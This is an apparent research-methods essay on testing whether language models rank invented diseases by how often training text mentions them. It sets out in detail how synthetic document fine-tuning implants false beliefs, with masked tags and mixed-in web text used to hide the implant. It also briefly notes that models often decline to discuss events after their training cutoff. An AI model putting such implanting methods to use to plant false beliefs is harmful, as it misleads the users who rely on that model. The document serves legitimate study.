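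A model can learn a question format from unrelated facts. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a 410-million-parameter model on invented capital cities. One copy trained on 1,000 facts written as plain statements, and the other on the same facts written in five ways, including questions and dialogue. Both then trained on 1,000 new facts, all written as plain statements.

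Both copies almost always gave the right capital for the new facts when the prompt was "The capital of X is". When the prompt was a list entry such as "- Capital of X:", a format neither had trained on, the first copy scored 0 per cent and the second 97.7 per cent. The earlier examples helped even when they were about another subject or were false. Averaged over two unfamiliar formats, accuracy was 1.2 per cent after plain statements, 94.4 per cent after examples about currencies, and 68.1 per cent after examples that gave the wrong capitals.

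So a model that fails to answer a question about a death toll may still have learned it. The test of magnitude recall should include a prompt in the same form as the training sentences. *How do language models learn facts?*, by Zucchet and colleagues, describes a test that needs no questions. It measures the probability the model assigns to the correct value at the point where that value appears in a newly worded sentence. With four equally common death tolls, a model that has learned only the four possible values would assign the correct one a probability of 25 per cent.

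Comparing two facts is harder than recalling them. In another paper of their series, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented people, taught them to compare facts about half of these people, such as whose university ranks higher, and tested them on the other half. With 100 possible values to rank, accuracy was barely better than guessing even after 2.5 million examples, unless the model wrote out both facts before answering. The small models' success with country areas is compatible with this result, because every country had appeared in example comparisons, whereas the people in Allen-Zhu and Li's test had not.

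A model that has never trained on comparisons of the sixteen diseases may therefore know two death tolls but be unable to use them in its choice. It might then choose by mention count simply because it has no other way to choose. Four possible tolls may be easier to compare than 100 possible values, but the researcher needs to check this by asking the model directly which disease kills more people.

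One solution is to use other fictional diseases to teach the model to compare. The examples would include equal numbers of questions about which of two diseases kills more people and about which one doctors described first. These extra diseases should all appear equally often, and their death tolls should be unrelated to when doctors first described them. None of the examples would mention the sixteen test diseases or include a question about which disease matters more.

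The second kind of example is included because Jang and colleagues also found that whether a model could retrieve a fact depended mainly on the last few words of the prompt. If every example ending in "is" were about deaths, the model might treat a question about importance as one about deaths just because it ended the same way. Even with both kinds of example, the examples may still push the model towards death tolls, because "matters more" is closer in meaning to "kills more people" than to "doctors described first". A second set of runs without the examples about deaths would show how large this effect is. A model this small may also not learn the meaning of "matters more" well enough for its answers to be informative.

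The examples should come before the documents about the sixteen diseases or be mixed in with them, because adding the examples afterwards could damage what the model has learned from those documents. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new people, its knowledge of the earlier people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones.

### When the mentions occur

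Two diseases mentioned equally often can affect the final model differently if their documents come at different times in training. In the main experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, a small model first learned which birthplaces, employers and so on were common overall. Its progress then stalled, and it began to link facts to particular people only later. During the stall, it was developing the internal connections needed to retrieve a fact from a name. The researchers conclude that the final model does not retain data it saw before the stall ended. Early documents about a disease might therefore do little to teach the model its death toll, even if they make the model more likely to produce its name.

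The stall was shorter when there were fewer people, or when some appeared much more often than others. Chan and colleagues mistakenly cite this result as a benefit of balanced data. After the stall, equal frequencies worked better, because the model takes longest to learn about the rarest people. Starting with a small group of people and adding the rest later gave some of both advantages. For the disease experiment, the researcher could start with the extra diseases and add the sixteen test diseases once the model can recall facts about the extras.

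Documents that come later in training usually have more influence on the final model. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) trained a small network on the same samples in different orders, with ten seeds. Some associations received extra samples. The network retained 23 per cent of those associations at the end of training when the extra samples came early, and over 99 per cent when they came late. It retained 46.5 per cent of the other associations under the early schedule and none under the late one.

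However, the best place may be before the very end of training. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, inserted text rich in computer code into different tenths of a training run and measured how well each resulting model predicted new code. The best position depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the weights. Documents that come when the learning rate is close to zero can hardly change the model. When the rate fell sharply after 70 per cent of the run, code worked best just before the fall.

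Models may also retain some information about when they encountered something in training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages and found that its internal states differed for things it had never encountered, things from earlier stages and things from recent stages. Nobody seems to have tested whether this difference affects judgments of importance. But if the documents about one disease happened to come late in training, an effect of recency could be mistaken for an effect of mention count.

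Shuffling the corpus does not guarantee that documents about a rarely mentioned disease are spread evenly through training. If ten documents are placed at random in a single pass, the chance that none lands in the last tenth is 35 per cent, while with 100 documents it is negligible. The researcher can divide the part of the run that covers the test diseases into ten equal stretches and put a tenth of each disease's documents in each. A side experiment could keep the mention counts the same and move all the documents about some diseases to the first or second half.

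### Checkpoints and seeds

Saving a checkpoint every 200 steps is frequent enough later in training but misses the beginning, so it would be better to add steps 10, 20, 50 and 100. At each checkpoint, the researcher should use the number of mentions so far. By step 200 of a two-epoch run like that of Chan and colleagues, a disease with 100 documents per epoch will have appeared in about five documents, and one with 10,000 in about 530.

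Three seeds give only a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was generally very consistent, with a few outliers. With three runs, a researcher could not tell whether one unusual result was an outlier or normal variation. A model's knowledge of a disease that appears in only 100 documents may also vary more between seeds than the overall measures in *PolyPythias*.

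Moving the disease names around the whole grid already takes sixteen runs, and each can have a different seed. The researcher should also repeat one arrangement of names with several seeds, because otherwise they can't separate the effect of the seed from that of the arrangement. On four H100 processors, the sixteen runs would take about 32 hours at the training length Chan and colleagues used, or a little over a week with ten passes over the disease documents.

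## Fine-tuning a larger model

A model with 70 billion weights can already answer questions about deaths, costs and priorities and compare two numbers, so a researcher who fine-tunes one can ask about importance in ordinary language and concentrate on the documents. However, the model already rates some problems as more serious than others, partly because of post-training that its developer may never have described in detail. It was also trained on an unknown amount of text about every real disease, and it has probably learned that problems that are written about often tend to be large.

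Fine-tuning a large model therefore shows how extra coverage affects a model that already has preferences, whereas training a small model from scratch can show whether mention count is enough to create a preference where none existed. Invented diseases are still the best subjects for fine-tuning experiments.

### Turning a claim into 40,000 documents

The obvious method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Believe It or Not* to implant 24 false claims, following the same steps for each. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F.

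1. They prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim holds. It included background, supporting evidence and consequences. For a claim about how financial traders behave, it named the scientist who discovered the effect and a hedge fund that profits from it.
2. A language model listed types of document, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It then came up with specific documents of each type and wrote them, at about 500 tokens each.
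3. A language model criticised and revised every draft. One round of this strengthened the trained model's belief, but a second round did not help.
4. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document. They masked it, meaning that the model processed the tag but training did not adjust the weights to predict it.
5. They mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta, to predict the mixture.

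They fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each weight matrix *W* fixed and learns a correction *BA* to add to it, where *B* has only a few columns and *A* only a few rows. With 64 columns in *B* and 64 rows in *A*, the correction to an 8,000 by 8,000 matrix takes about 1 million numbers instead of 64 million. A correction with one column and one row worked much less well after one pass through the documents, but it implanted claims strongly after ten passes.

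Writing the documents for one claim cost about 80 dollars with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 16 dollars with a cheaper model.

### Whether the model uses what it has learned

To judge importance by size, a model has to use a death toll rather than just recite it. Slocum and colleagues tested this kind of use with three types of indirect questions. A model trained on the cake claim had to write code for a smart oven, explain the safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

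The fine-tuned models mostly answered as if the claim were true, except on the most absurd claims. So did models that had only received the claim in their prompt. A technique that edits single associations directly in the weights did much worse.

The difference between fine-tuning and prompting appeared when the researchers challenged the claim. The fine-tuned models mostly kept to it, while the prompted ones often gave it up. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against them for four turns. Longer reasoning, up to 1,200 tokens, made no consistent difference in a fine-tuned Qwen model.

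The last set of tests used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe that had learned to separate true from false statements on other subjects usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-weight model and looked for any linear pattern that would pick out the false ones. They found one for most of the claims, but not for the most plausible. (A difference in activations does not prove disbelief, since the probe may respond to some other peculiarity of the documents.)

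Some models were inconsistent. One trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A disease experiment should therefore test whether a model recalls the death toll both directly and indirectly, for example by asking how many hospital beds the disease fills. If the model reports a million deaths but plans for a few hundred patients, it has not really learned the toll.

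Slocum and colleagues note that they tested isolated facts, not normative beliefs. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes work with Google's Gemini 3 Flash on character traits, which are closer to values, but not on judgments about issues. This gap matters less for a disease experiment, because its documents should supply only facts and mentions. If they also implanted a view of what matters, the experiment would be circular.

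### Death tolls the model finds implausible

How well a claim took hold depended strongly on how plausible it was beforehand. Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four groups: events set after the model's training text ends, false versions of earlier events, subtle technical falsehoods, and blatant ones such as the false law of gravity above. The blatant claims were the most fragile.

They also tried to predict success before training. They gave the original model multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to the false answer relative to the true one. The logarithm of this relative probability accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most later tests. Asking the original model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

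The same measurement would help with the sixteen diseases, because a model may discount a toll of a million more than a toll of 1,000. Before training, the researcher can ask the model how many people Dorvane disease kills, offer the four tolls as answers, and record the probability the model assigns to each. If a million is far less probable than 1,000, it will probably be harder to implant, and a narrower range of tolls would be safer.

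Another option is to date all the diseases after the end of the model's training text. Their absence from that text is then no evidence against them, so even a large toll is believable. However, models often decline to discuss events they place after their cutoff. When Slocum and colleagues asked open questions about such events, the original model declined about half the time and the fine-tuned ones about 20 per cent of the time. A new disease may also seem urgent because it is new, but this doesn't bias the comparison if all sixteen are equally new.

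### How many documents, and what kind

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per claim. The models typically began to believe a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is far more than the 100 documents stating each disease's toll suggested for a small model. One number about an unknown disease should be easier to learn than a story that contradicts what the model knows, so 2,000 documents per toll is probably a cautious estimate.

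Suppose every disease has 2,000 documents that state its toll, and each disease is mentioned in a total of 2,000, 4,309, 9,283 or 20,000 documents (illustrative counts, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale). The sixteen diseases then need 142,368 documents, or about 71 million tokens, which would cost around 285 dollars to write at the higher price above. The most-mentioned diseases have only ten times as many documents as the least-mentioned, which makes it harder to estimate an exchange rate precisely.

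The researcher could write fewer documents and repeat them. Slocum and colleagues found that, with the same number of training steps, far fewer distinct documents worked about as well for plausible claims. For one implausible claim about programming, however, belief on open questions fell from 80 to 50 per cent when they used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000. Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that three passes over a smaller set often worked best in experiments at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Repetition is acceptable in the disease experiment if documents about every disease are repeated equally often.

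Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different writing prompts used to produce them. Using more prompts made little difference to how models answered direct questions about the claim, but greatly improved their answers to indirect ones. A model trained on 2,000 near-identical statements of a death toll might therefore pass a recall test perfectly and still make little use of the toll when judging importance, which would make mention count look more influential than it is.

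The researchers also revised a set of poor documents to find out which faults mattered. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly helped a lot, while making the documents more realistic helped much less. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them all, had no clear effect. This is useful because quoting the World Health Organization suggests that a disease is important, and leaving the quotation out should not make the model learn the disease's toll less well.

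Even when every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, belief fell only for the blatantly false claims. If mentions work similarly, an article that dismisses a disease as trivial could still make a model more likely to name it. A side experiment could test this by adding such articles about a few diseases.

In the standard procedure, the world description spells out a claim's consequences. For a deadly disease these would be full hospitals and emergency budgets, which hint at importance, so documents that don't give a death toll need a separate description that leaves these consequences out. Language models also repeat themselves when they write in bulk. Højmark and Scheurer found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in their synthetic text, and now put randomly generated names into the writing prompts.

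### When training makes a name come up everywhere

The main hazard of fine-tuning is that it raises an issue's salience, or how readily the model brings it up. One claim that Slocum and colleagues implanted was that expert advisers to the United States drug regulator had voted unanimously for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained on this claim might mention Relyvrio when asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy. Models trained without the masked tag and the web texts brought up their implanted claims much more than the original model did, even when answering distantly related questions.

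When the researchers asked the models which *false* information they had recently learned, some named the implanted claim, but they named it about as often when asked which *true* information they had learned. They were apparently producing whatever came up most easily, whether or not they treated it as true.

For this reason, a mention-count experiment could give a badly misleading result. A model that brings up Dorvane disease in career advice will probably also name it when asked about the world's worst diseases. The researcher might report that the model judges importance by coverage, when training had only made it name the disease in answer to almost any question.

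Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found signs of this inside the models. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they amplified this difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text like its training documents even in reply to unrelated requests. An AI agent that had these results and could send each model five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of 33 models. An agent without the results did so for 39 per cent, even with fifty prompts.

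The paper's explanation is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model reduces its prediction error by making text about cakes more likely in every context. Cancelling the shift in activations made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. In two of the three models tested, it also made them better at predicting ordinary text, as this explanation implies.

With sixteen diseases, the documents' shared subject is disease in general, which favours none of them. But the model reduces its error most by being ready to write about the four most-mentioned diseases, which account for 56 per cent of the disease documents. Even with an equal number of web texts mixed in, each of the four would make up 7 per cent of the fine-tuning documents, compared with about 0.5 per cent for each of the most-mentioned diseases in the corpus for a small model. Fine-tuning could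 therefore greatly exaggerate an effect that is slight in ordinary pretraining.

Adding ordinary text reduces the problem. Minder and colleagues kept the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and varied the number of web texts. One web text per ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and two per document made the steered text close to an untrained model's. But the web texts also weakened belief in the implanted claims, especially in the smallest Llama model.

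The masked tag further reduces the model's tendency to bring up the claim. Every synthetic document opens with the tag, so the model can learn to write about the claim only after the tag, which users never type. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, using both the tag and web text left the models almost unable to name what they had been trained on, with little loss of belief. The models still brought up the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

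The learning rate may affect whether this separation holds. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model on documents that each followed a prompt containing the relevant false fact. At the lowest of three learning rates, the model accepted the fact only when the prompt included it, but at the two higher rates it also accepted the fact without the prompt.

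Suppressing salience too much can keep a model from using what it learned. Højmark and Scheurer often found that a model could state an implanted claim when asked but did not use it while working on a task. They removed the tag, and in some experiments the web text too, to make the claim come up more. In a disease experiment, the tag might suppress the death tolls as well as the disease names, so a model that seemed unaffected by coverage might not be using the documents.

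The safest course is to train the main model both with and without the tag. The researcher would then count how often each version names each disease when answering unrelated questions. If the tag removes the preference for heavily covered diseases but the tolls still influence the model's choices, the preference probably arose because the names came up too easily. If the preference remains in a model that never raises the diseases unprompted, this explanation is much less likely.

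### Beliefs that the text never states

Documents without a death toll are supposed to reveal nothing about a disease's importance. Avoiding words such as "serious" may not be enough to ensure this, because a model can learn a belief that its training text only implies. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions came from someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves, such as being incapable or being lovable. At most 1.2 per cent of the reactions contained words that named the belief.

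The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire in which each situation had six possible replies, one for each belief. They analysed only the parts that differed in kind from the training text, such as explaining why something had happened. Before training, replies matched a given belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average, as expected by chance. After training, they matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often.

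This is good evidence that a model can pick up a belief that its training text hardly ever names, but weaker evidence that *tone* can implant one, because the reactions implied the belief through what the person thought as well as how they sounded. Whether a belief was positive or negative, which is the factor closest to tone, explained 30 per cent of the variation in how replies shifted, and adding the specific belief raised this to 40 per cent. But when Wu and colleagues trained only on the half of the sentences from which the belief was harder to infer, the belief still spread to the other parts of the questionnaire, though the overall shift was 4.3 points smaller.

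A belief about oneself may also spread differently from a belief about a disease. The format of the text affected the result too. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies in a conversation, 16.5 when they were another person's reported thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a worksheet. Hints in documents may therefore have less effect than hints in chats, but they probably still do some harm.

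This is a particular concern with models that outsiders can fine-tune only on conversations. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic chats to implant claims in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which worked very well. If the assistant in such chats sounds worried about a disease, the model might learn that the disease matters even if no one in them says so.

A researcher can measure how much such hints matter by giving all the diseases equal mention counts and equal tolls, then adding documents in which people react with alarm to half of the diseases. Someone might cancel a trip or phone a relative in tears, without calling the disease serious. The resulting change in importance judgments would show how thoroughly to exclude emotional reactions from the main corpus.

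### Comparison models

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the content of the training text. Wu and colleagues trained three of their models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. That training alone raised the share of answers expressing the belief "I am worthy" by 13.9 to 24.4 points. Training on reactions that implied the belief added another 5.0 to 16.7 points. Without the neutral models, the researchers would have attributed the whole increase to the implied belief.

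The disease experiment needs three comparison models as well as the main one. All four train with the same settings on 142,368 synthetic documents and an equal number of web texts.

| Model | Documents per disease | Documents on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 2,000 to 20,000 | 0 |
| Equal counts | 8,898 | 0 |
| Magnitude statements only | 2,000 | 110,368 |
| Unrelated documents | 0 | 142,368 |

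The documents on other subjects could be about invented museums or rivers, in the same mix of genres.

The main model and the equal-counts model train on the same total number of documents about diseases and the same death-toll statements. They differ only in how the remaining documents are divided among the diseases. If a disease ranks higher with 20,000 documents than with 8,898, and lower with 2,000, the uneven coverage caused the change in rank.

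In the model trained only on magnitude statements, every training document about a disease gives its death toll. The equal-counts model is also trained on 6,898 documents about each disease that don't give the toll. If it relies less on death tolls than the first model, the extra text probably makes the tolls harder to retrieve. In the main model, this effect would be strongest for the most-covered diseases, so the researcher would have to allow for it before attributing their rank to coverage.

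The model trained on unrelated documents has never encountered the sixteen diseases, so any preference among them must come from the names or the form of the question. It also shows the general effects of this kind of training. Højmark and Scheurer report that after fine-tuning, between 2 and 10 per cent of the answers from one OpenAI model with 120 billion weights ended in gibberish, while another company's model had almost none. They also measured lower scores on general tests of ability. A damaged model might rely on familiar names because it has become worse at comparing numbers.

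### One model for all the diseases or one for each

Slocum and colleagues usually implanted one claim per model, but their 8-billion-parameter model held forty at once, so a single model can probably learn about all sixteen diseases. A single model is also the natural choice for measuring preferences, because a model trained only on Dorvane disease has no information about Kelmire disease and can't sensibly compare the two. It could compare Dorvane with real diseases, but their coverage in its earlier training is unknown.

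Separate models also concentrate all the salience on one name, and they may become worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things, including Hogwarts and an invented river, were real or fictional, and measured the probability of the answer "real". Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to make this distinction, while a model trained on documents about roughly a thousand facts kept most of it. The comparison is confounded because the second model also received each fact in its prompt and trained on true facts and ordinary instructions.

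Their test is still worth using to check whether the model treats the sixteen diseases as fictional. If it treats the diseases with little coverage as less likely to be real, it may rank them low for that reason.

When all sixteen diseases share a model, giving one of them more documents also reduces the others' share of the coverage. Training separate models would avoid this. A researcher could train two models with Dorvane as the only invented disease, using 2,000 documents about it in one and 20,000 in the other, and fill the rest of both training sets with unrelated documents. Each model would then rank Dorvane against the same list of real diseases. A higher rank in the second model would show that extra documents can raise a disease's importance even when no other invented disease loses coverage.

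## Measuring importance judgments

After a model has trained on the disease documents, the researcher measures which diseases it treats as important. The result depends partly on how the researcher asks. The table gives a sample question for each of the four main measures.

| Measure | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which is the more important problem, Dorvane disease or Kelmire disease? Answer with the name only. |
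| Rating | How important a problem is Dorvane disease, from 1 (very unimportant) to 7 (very important)? Answer with the number only. |
| Budget | Divide $100 million between Dorvane disease and Kelmire disease according to how much each problem matters. |
| Open list | What are the five most important health problems in the world? |

Pairwise choice is the best main measure. It needs no rating scale, and even a small model can answer by completing a sentence. It also tests the two explanations directly on the 36 pairs in which one disease has more documents and the other has more deaths.

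### Ratings and comparisons

With sixteen diseases and seven possible ratings, some diseases must tie, and a model that gives every deadly disease a 6 or a 7 will produce many ties. Researchers can get a finer measure by averaging the seven ratings, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to it. If a model gives 6 a probability of 60 per cent and 7 a probability of 40 per cent, its average rating is 6.4.

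Models may also be better at ranking things than at rating them on a scale. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models how much eight Japanese and South Korean parties emphasised various policy issues. The correct answers came from the Manifesto Project, whose coders record what share of a party's manifesto deals with each issue. In one version of the question, the model compared four parties and named those that emphasised the issue most and least. In the other, it rated a single party on a four-level scale from "not really addressed" to "core priority".

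The models correctly named the party with the most emphasis 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent for always guessing the same party. They chose the correct level for a single party only 22.4 per cent of the time, which is below the 37.9 per cent they would have scored by always answering with the lowest level. When the prompt included the correct levels, accuracy rose to 95.6 per cent, so the models could use the scale.

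The models mostly placed parties too high, calling an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2 per cent of cases when the manifestos justified this in 33.7 per cent. Attia and Chudziak suggest that the models can rank the parties but not estimate the levels, because people often write that one party cares more about welfare than another and rarely give percentages. But the question offered only the labels, without the percentages they stood for. A model could estimate the shares well and still apply "core priority" to smaller shares than the label was meant to cover.

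This matters less for importance ratings, because no disease has a correct level and only the differences between ratings count. In the party study, the models' levels still contained useful information about order. In the 36 cases where the levels put one party clearly first, it was the right party 52.8 per cent of the time, while direct comparisons were right in 60.0 per cent of the same cases. Thirty-six cases are too few to show that the two methods are equally good. Attia and Chudziak regard questions about importance as a natural next test.

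Ratings and choices can also differ in how closely they follow mention count. In the OLMo popularity study, pairwise rankings followed it more closely than direct scores did. An experiment that used only one measure could therefore overstate or understate the effect of mention count.

### Dividing a budget

Asking a model to divide a budget shows how much more important it judges one disease to be than another, while asking it to choose between names does not. However, the amounts are hard to interpret when there are many diseases. If a model divided $100 million among all sixteen in proportion to deaths, each of the deadliest would get $22.5 million and each of the least deadly $22,500. A model that rounds to the nearest million would give the least deadly nothing. Asking about two or four diseases at a time avoids most of this problem.

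The amounts also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models rate requests for aid, rank them, or divide money among them. The benchmark measures, among other things, the gap in funding between applicants whose hardship had structural causes and those who had brought it on themselves. The median gap across models was $165 when the prompt mentioned only "funding priority", $280 when the instruction was to judge by need, and $381 when it was to judge by merit. The order of the models varied less across prompts than the dollar amounts did. Researchers should therefore compare amounts only between models that received the same wording.

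In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, the four models gave health an average of 18.6 per cent of social spending, compared with about 27.5 per cent in the real budgets. The difference does not show that the models undervalue health, because the real figure partly reflects commitments that governments made decades ago. A question about a new fund with no existing commitments is easier to interpret than one about a budget for existing services.

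### Why open lists mix importance with ease of recall

A model can include a disease in an open list only if it recalls the disease, so it might rate Kelmire disease extremely important when asked about it and still never name it unprompted. Attia and Chudziak cite a study by Calderon and colleagues in which leading models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent of them without extra computation before answering. The study tested facts rather than judgments, but failing to recall a disease's name would also keep it off a list.

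Frequent mentions of a disease in training, especially in fine-tuning, make the model more likely to produce its name, so they could move it up the list without changing how important the model judges it to be.

The researcher can estimate how much ease of recall affects the lists by also asking for any five diseases and for the five least important ones. Suppose that a model names Dorvane in 40 of 100 lists of important diseases, 38 of 100 lists of any diseases and 35 of 100 lists of unimportant ones (illustrative figures). Nearly all of its appearances are then due to ease of recall. If the counts are 40, 10 and 2, the model's judgment of importance probably has a large effect on whether it names Dorvane.

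Open lists are still worth including because people often ask chatbots for them. If coverage affects lists but not pairwise choices, it changes which diseases the model mentions but not how it ranks diseases named in the question.

### Both orders and several wordings

Asking about every pair in both orders reveals any preference for the first or second option and lets the researcher correct for it.

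Suppose the model's preference for Dorvane over Kelmire is *d* in log-odds, and being named first adds *p* to a disease's log-odds. The log-odds of choosing Dorvane are then *d* + *p* when the question names Dorvane first and *d* − *p* when it names Kelmire first. The average of the two is *d*, so the effect of position cancels out.

Averaging the two orders works better with probabilities than with the names the model gives. If, for example, *d* is 0.5 and *p* is 2, the model chooses Dorvane with a probability of 92 per cent when it comes first and 18 per cent when it comes second. Someone who recorded only the likelier name would get the first-named disease both times and conclude that the model had no preference. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.5, or a 62 per cent probability of choosing Dorvane. The calculation assumes that position has the same effect in both orders, which may not be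 exactly true.

Researchers need several wordings of the question because each suggests a slightly different criterion. "Which disease is more serious?" could refer to how ill each patient becomes, while the answer to "Which should be a higher priority?" can also depend on whether money would help. If the wordings give different rankings, the researcher should report them separately as well as averaging them. Half the wordings should ask which disease matters less, to detect a model that simply prefers one name.

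Asking about the 120 pairs in six wordings and two orders takes 1,440 questions per model. Sixteen models would need 23,040 questions, but each answer is only a few tokens long. Every question should start a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

### Models that don't use their own numbers

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, by Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, is the most useful study for designing these questions. It compared the factual choices of ten models with figures from the same models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families.

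The researchers took ten numerical attributes from Wikidata, including the heights of buildings, the populations of cities, the lengths of rivers and the hotness of peppers. They paired each of up to 1,000 items per attribute with one item from the lower half of the values and one from the upper half. They asked the model about each pair in both orders, using three wordings that asked for the larger item and three that asked for the smaller. They also asked for each item's value in three wordings and kept the model's most confident answer.

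In ordinary data, possible cues such as popularity and size are correlated. The more popular of two countries had the larger population in 68 per cent of pairs, so a model could do quite well by choosing the more famous country. Among chemical elements, the more popular one had the higher atomic number in only 24 per cent of pairs, because light elements such as hydrogen and oxygen are more famous.

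To separate the cues, the researchers classified every question by whether popularity, position, word association and the model's own figures each pointed to the correct answer. They measured word association by checking whether an item's name was closer to words like "longest" or to words like "shortest" in a standard map of word meanings.

The four cues give sixteen combinations. The researchers found the rarest combination for each wording and randomly selected the same number of questions from each of the others. In this balanced subset, each cue is right half the time and is unrelated to the other three. But balancing after the fact left only about 2 per cent of the country questions for most models. In the disease experiment, mention count and deaths are balanced before training, so the researcher can use every pair.

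Lehmann and colleagues measured each cue with a risk ratio, which is the chance of a correct answer when the cue is right divided by the chance when the cue is wrong. If a model's accuracy is 60 per cent when the more popular item is the larger one and 50 per cent when it isn't, the risk ratio for popularity is 1.2.

| Cue | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Position | The largest of the surface cues in every model; almost 2 for the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model |
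| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Word association | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own figures | About 1.5 in the largest models |

These ratios aren't suitable for comparing models. A gain of 10 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.2 when accuracy starts at 50 per cent, but only 1.125 when it starts at 80 per cent.

For the smallest models, a regression using only popularity, position and word association predicted choices better than the models' own numerical estimates did. The gap between the two estimates mattered more in larger models. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was 0.79 standard deviations larger on questions where the model followed its estimates than on questions where it followed these surface cues. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the difference was 0.04. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters had more accurate estimates than some much larger models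 but made worse choices.

The study may exaggerate how much knowledge the models leave unused, because it scored numerical answers more generously than choices. If an answer contained several numbers, the researchers used the one closest to the truth. They scored the choice in each order separately, so a model that always picked the first-named item would score 50 per cent, even if averaging its log-odds over both orders would have shown the right preference. This difference in scoring does not explain the effect of popularity in the balanced subset.

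### Letting the model write out its reasoning

Lehmann and colleagues also let three Qwen models write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering. On average, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement between the models' choices and their own figures rose by nearly the same amount. In the two larger models, the effects of popularity, position and word association became negligible. In the smallest model, popularity and word association mattered about as much as before, and position remained decisive.

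The written reasoning was often a poor guide to how the model had decided. In many of the examples the researchers read, the model seemed to have chosen an answer before it produced any numbers. Sometimes it also used different numbers from those it gave when asked directly. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model gave the height of Mount Davis as 2,160 metres when asked directly, but used about 1,482 metres when judging whether it was lower than Grand Colombier. The real height is 979 metres. The first figure would have led to the wrong answer, but the model used the second and answered correctly.

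A disease experiment should measure importance both with and without reasoning. If a preference for frequently mentioned diseases disappears when the model reasons, the preference may affect only quick answers. The researcher should also record any death tolls the model gives in its reasoning, since it may recall a toll there that it could not give when asked directly.

### Checking whether choices follow the death tolls

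The same method gives a way to check magnitude recall and find out whether the model uses what it recalls.

1. Ask how many people each disease kills a year, in several wordings and separate conversations. One wording should follow the form of the training documents. Since the four tolls are tenfold steps apart, an answer can count as correct if it is closer to the right toll than to the others on a logarithmic scale, so 25,000 would count as 10,000.
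2. Work out which disease in each pair is deadlier according to the model's own answers.
3. Ask which disease kills more people, in both orders.
4. Ask which disease matters more, in both orders and all six wordings.
5. Compare the choices with the model's own figures as well as the true ones.

The last step matters because a model may learn the wrong death toll and then use it. If it believes that Kelmire kills a million people when the documents give 1,000, ranking Kelmire first shows that it recalled the toll wrongly, not that it judged importance badly.

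The 96 pairs with different tolls then fall into several groups.

| States the right order of tolls | Picks the deadlier disease | Ranks the deadlier disease as more important | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | It has not learned the tolls |
| No | Yes | Yes | It knows which is deadlier but cannot give the figures, or it guessed |
| Yes | No | No | It knows the figures but does not use them in comparisons |
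| Yes | Yes | No | It can compare the tolls, but judges importance by something else |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Its judgment is consistent with the tolls |

The fourth row is the best evidence that coverage affects importance judgments themselves, but only if the model prefers the much-covered disease. The second row resembles the result for political parties, but that pattern should be less common here because the documents give tolls and never compare two diseases.

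A single pair can land in any row by chance, so the share of pairs in each row is more informative than any one pair. If a model guesses every answer, about an eighth of its pairs will still land in the last row.
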